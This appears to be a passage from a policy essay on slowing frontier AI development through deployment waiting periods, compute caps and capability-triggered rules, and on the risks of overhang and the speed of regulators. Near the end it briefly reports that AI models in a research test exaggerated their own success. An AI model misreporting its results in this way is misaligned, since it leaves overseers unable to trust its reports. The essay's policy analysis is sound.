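A simple model shows how much this could achieve. Suppose AI does all the research, its output is proportional to its quality, and the pace of progress doubles at regular intervals. If companies can use only AI that is at least one waiting period old, the pace grows more slowly:

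new growth rate = old growth rate × e^(−new growth rate × wait)

| Time for the pace to double without a wait | With 14 days | With 90 days | With 9 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 12.3 months | 13.9 months | 17.2 months |
| 6 months | 6.3 months | 7.8 months | 10.7 months |
| 3 months | 3.3 months | 4.7 months | 7.2 months |

A 90-day wait is useful because it slows a fast feedback loop proportionally more than a slow one, since AI improves more in 90 days when progress is fast. But the pace of progress keeps doubling in every case, so a fixed wait cannot stop a loop that would otherwise run away.

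Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, gives estimates from a more detailed model. A wait of 60 to 90 days, starting in January 2027, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and AI that can do nearly all office work by three and a half to five months. These estimates are medians of wide ranges and rest on the generous assumption that the wait applies to every small improvement.

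Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) notes that the wait could grow over time. Lifland estimates that the wait would delay the same two milestones by about two and four weeks if Anthropic kept it up throughout the takeoff. Anthropic also postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, but in Lifland's model the resulting delay is only two or three days, because the company's other research continues.

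### Is 60 to 90 days long enough?

The response times recorded so far give a mixed answer:

| Response | Time taken | Fits within the wait? |
|---|---|---|
| US order on Claude Fable 5 | 3 days | Yes |
| METR's measurement of a time horizon | At least 1–2 weeks | Yes |
| Installing a software fix (median) | 43 days | Yes, once the fix exists |
| METR's assessment inside Anthropic | 11 weeks | Only if the wait is near 90 days |
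| First deadlines under the White House Accord | 3 months | Just misses |
| Anthropic's slowest safeguards | A year or more | No |
| California's SB 53 | 23 months | No |
| EU duties for general-purpose models | 32 months | No |

The wait gives evaluators time to examine an AI model and officials time to use their existing powers, but it is far too short to pass a new law. Even the total delay in Lifland's model, at most five months, is less than a sixth of the time the European duties took.

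The wait also covers only the use of a model in AI research. A company could sell the model to the public on the first day, so the wait gives little direct help to a hospital that needs to install fixes.

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds the voluntary delay hopelessly short. On his optimistic assumption that six more generations of Claude separate the start of rapid self-improvement from the dangerous stage, a 14-day wait for each generation would total 84 days. Lifland would also like a longer period than Amodei proposes, and in August Lifland and colleagues suggested nine months.

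Any such rule needs enforcement, because a company could secretly run its new model on chips that nobody monitors. To address this, Lifland (2026) proposes in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that companies report how they use their computing power and that outside auditors check the reports.

### China and regulatory capture

Critics of a slowdown, including House Speaker Mike Johnson, warn that China would catch up. Amodei says American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead, according to Parekh (2026) in *AI*. A two-month delay would use up a sixth to a third of a lead that size if Chinese companies kept their pace.

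If Chinese companies took the lead while the United States slowed down, they might not keep it. Lifland and colleagues argue that Chinese companies learn from American models and steal American methods, so slower progress in the United States would slow China too. In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Parrack (2026) adds that the United States has about nine times as much computing power for AI as China. A leading American company has perhaps 3.5 times as much as a Chinese rival, which might let it do research 1.9 times as fast from the same starting point. It could make up lost ground if export controls on chips hold.

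The China objection is weak against a 90-day wait and much stronger against a long slowdown by one country. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead, so it would probably require an agreement with China.

Sacks calls Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that a powerful company is shaping the rules to suit itself. He argues that large developers can afford the fixed costs of audits, while small companies with many custom models cannot. But the plan applies only to companies at or near the frontier, which answers his objection as long as the law defines the frontier well.

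Sacks makes a better point about compute thresholds. In October he criticised a draft bill, which he said Anthropic had written, for treating any model trained with more than 10^25 operations as a frontier model. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reports that he warned this would eventually cover much of Silicon Valley. The European threshold is the same number, so it has the same weakness. A definition based on the best current models, such as those within 15 ECI points of the highest score, would not expand to cover small companies, but it would require reliable measurement.

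### Limits on computing power, and the overhang argument

A waiting period restricts which AI a company can use in research. Governments could instead restrict how much computing power the research gets. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose capping the share of computing power that companies devote to making AI more capable and moving the rest to serving customers and safety research. They roughly estimate that a 15% cap starting in January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) would ideally combine a cap with a waiting period, because the cap takes effect at once and the waiting period has more lasting benefits.

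The main technical objection to such limits is that they may create an overhang, a stock of chips and methods that companies cannot fully use until a limit ends. If companies then use the whole stock at once, the limit will have turned gradual growth in capability into a jump.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested common limits based partly on perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. The limits would last until researchers could understand and monitor AI well enough (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026, *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*). Anthropic replied that companies could rely more on reinforcement learning and spend the time finding better ways to train models, according to Lorica (2026) in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 predicted text about equally well after their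 initial training, but their capability scores were 127 and 149. A limit on initial training alone would have missed that difference, which is about 19 months of progress at 14 points a year.

The policy writer Anton Leicht also opposes stopping. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice* (2026), he calls it a blunder to halt progress and resume later in a worse position. *Contra Leicht on AI Pauses*, a reply to his earlier essay, lists today's small overhang among Leicht's reasons for thinking AI is going fairly well.

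How bad an overhang would be depends on how much progress it stores up and on what institutions do in the meantime. The invented regulator starts with a gap of 20 ECI points, halves it every year when AI stands still, and can tolerate 25. Suppose all AI progress stops and then resumes:

| Length of the pause | Gap if half the missed progress arrives at once | Gap if all of it arrives at once |
|---|---|---|
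| 1 year | 17 | 24 |
| 2 years | 19 | 33 |

If half the missed progress arrives at once, the regulator ends up closer to the frontier than before the pause. If all of it arrives at once, a one-year pause leaves the regulator just within its limit, but a two-year pause puts it well over. Nobody knows the true share, but it is probably smaller if the restrictions also cover experiments, because companies would find fewer new methods to store up.

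The regulator also has to keep working during the pause. Legislatures tend to act under pressure, and a pause removes some of it. A government that revised nothing during a year-long pause would be no better prepared for the jump in capability that followed.

Lifting a limit in stages would avoid most of the overhang, but somebody would have to decide when each stage begins. A commentary published by the National University of Singapore criticises Anthropic's call for a slowdown for not specifying what alignment research must achieve before development can safely resume. Pachocki's version at least ties the end of the limit to a milestone. A waiting period avoids most of the problem because training continues and each wait ends on a known date.

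### A head start for defenders

If one company makes a jump, it can hold the model back until the rest of the field has nearly caught up. The public would then get the new capability roughly when the old trend predicted. Anthropic held back models of Claude Mythos Preview's class for about two months, much less than that model's estimated lead over the trend in hacking.

A new AI capability first appears in the models of one or a few companies, then spreads to many others as the cost of reproducing it falls. In 2025, the AI policy researcher Helen Toner called the period before this spread an adaptation buffer. She argued that societies should use the time to prepare, and that trying to stop the spread indefinitely is the wrong goal.

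Project Glasswing gave its first partners a nine-week buffer before the public release, and even that was tight. An organisation typically takes 43 days to install a fix, which leaves only 20 days to find the flaw, confirm it and write the fix. The partners that joined a week before the release could hardly have finished in time.

A developer cannot fully control the length of the buffer, because competitors may reach the same ability first, as they had before the PHP emergency. Leicht worries that defenders may still be dealing with Mythos when a downloadable model of the same strength arrives. But a developer can avoid shortening the buffer through its own releases. Parekh reports that Anthropic has paused general releases of new frontier models until it has better classifiers against misuse.

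Early access also favours organisations with engineers to spare. A volunteer maintainer who already has hundreds of unread reports gains little from another source of them. Early access would help such projects more if it came with money for people to check reports and write fixes.

### Preparing before the change

Jamie Bernardi and colleagues proposed a broader framework for societal adaptation in 2024. They assume that a capability will spread and ask how to reduce the harm it does. A society can make harmful use less likely, stop it from causing harm, or limit the damage afterwards. Against AI hacking, for example, police could pursue attackers, companies could install fixes faster, and hospitals could keep paper procedures to use when their computers fail. The paper procedures would help whichever model the attacker used, so hospitals could prepare them without forecasting AI capabilities.

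A government agency that already has expert staff doesn't have to wait to recruit them, just as a population with enough existing genetic variation doesn't have to wait for a new mutation in evolutionary rescue. Evaluators who already worked inside a company could start with much of the knowledge that METR needed eleven weeks to gather at Anthropic. Amodei compares them to the supervisors who work inside banks, and Anthropic has begun working with such a team. Evaluators with a legal right of access would also not depend on the company's goodwill. But Leicht doubts that even evaluators inside the company could keep track of what was happening if AI begins to build its own successors quickly.

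Legislators can save more time with capability-triggered rules, which take effect when tests show that a model has a certain ability. The long debate over the bill happens in advance, so officials only have to measure the model when it appears. Amodei favours such a system, in which an agency would block models that pass capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security. According to Parekh, he prefers it to a limit on computing power because it rewards companies for making models safer. Lifland and colleagues would adjust limits on computing power according to ECI scores and include some private benchmarks to make cheating harder.

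Both versions depend on accurate measurement. A 5-point error in an ECI score would make a rule tied to that score take effect about four months early or late. Companies would have a strong reason to dispute the result, as the argument over Anthropic's own acceleration threshold shows. Lifland thinks governments should have the power to block models but sees no way to avoid contested judgments. A trigger that starts an inspection or a waiting period works better than one that bans a model outright, because a mistake does less harm.

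Governments can also prepare emergency powers. Leicht expects politicians to intervene eventually, and if nobody has prepared a better tool, they may shut down one or two companies. The Commerce Department's order of June 2026 was similarly blunt. A better power would require officials to consult technical staff before acting, publish their reasons and let the order expire after a few weeks unless they renewed it. Amodei also wants a defined process to prevent "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls". Such safeguards reduce the danger of abuse, but a determined government could still use the power to punish a company it disliked.

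Whether faster revision or better preparation helps more depends on how AI advances. Give the invented regulator one improvement at a time. It either halves its gap every six months instead of every year, or keeps its old speed but has a prepared plan that closes 15 points at once and works only once:

| Regulator | After a jump of 18 points | After progress doubles to 28 points a year |
|---|---|---|
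| No improvement | Over its limit for almost two years | Over its limit after 5 months, permanently |
| Faster revision | Over its limit for about seven weeks | Never over its limit |
| Prepared plan | Back within its limit as soon as the plan takes effect | Over its limit after about 16 months, permanently |

An 18-point jump would be more than twice the size of any step in the ECI record. The emergency plan works best against such a jump, since seven weeks could be long enough for irreversible harm. Against a lasting acceleration, the plan only provides about a year, which the regulator must use to become faster. Faster revision helps somewhat in both cases because it leaves a smaller gap before the jump arrives. The acceleration since 2024 makes faster revision more urgent than the plan, but it takes years to build, and a legislature could prepare the plan sooner.

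### Using AI to speed up oversight

Better AI could also make institutions faster, so that their speed of correction rises along with the speed of progress. If both doubled, the regulator's gap would stay the same. This is the main hope behind AI-assisted oversight, and it is most realistic for searching, reading and testing.

Anthropic already uses AI this way. Its staff have found and fixed over 18,000 security issues in the company's own systems, and Parekh notes that its models found many of them. The 14-day wait also helps, because it lets safety and security teams use a new model before the people who work on capabilities can. Regulators could have AI run routine tests on every model, compare a company's incident reports with its safety framework, or draft a technical standard for experts to correct. Faster drafting could be valuable because missing standards delayed Europe's high-risk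 rules.

But people still have to check AI models' results. Models found software flaws faster than maintainers could confirm them, and the models in Epoch AI's research test exaggerated their own success. An overseer who relies on a company's model to inspect that company's next model also needs evidence that the two do not share a blind spot.

Even perfect AI tools would shorten only part of the process. If AI had helped Europe notice the problem with ChatGPT ten times as fast, the new duties would have taken 27.5 months instead of 32. Part of the remaining time went to companies changing their products and part to legislators bargaining, and having AI write the drafts would not make either ten times as fast.

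Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares political institutions to Treebeard, the tree-like creature in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to greet another tree. Some of that slowness is waste that software could remove, but the rest is harder to give up. Legislators who disagree about how much risk to accept have to persuade one another, and letting an AI settle the matter would take the decision away from elected representatives. Trust in an auditor also takes time, because people learn whether the auditor is reliable by seeing how its past judgments turned out. An agency can use AI to summarise ten thousand public comments overnight, but the people who write them first need time to work out how a rule would affect them.
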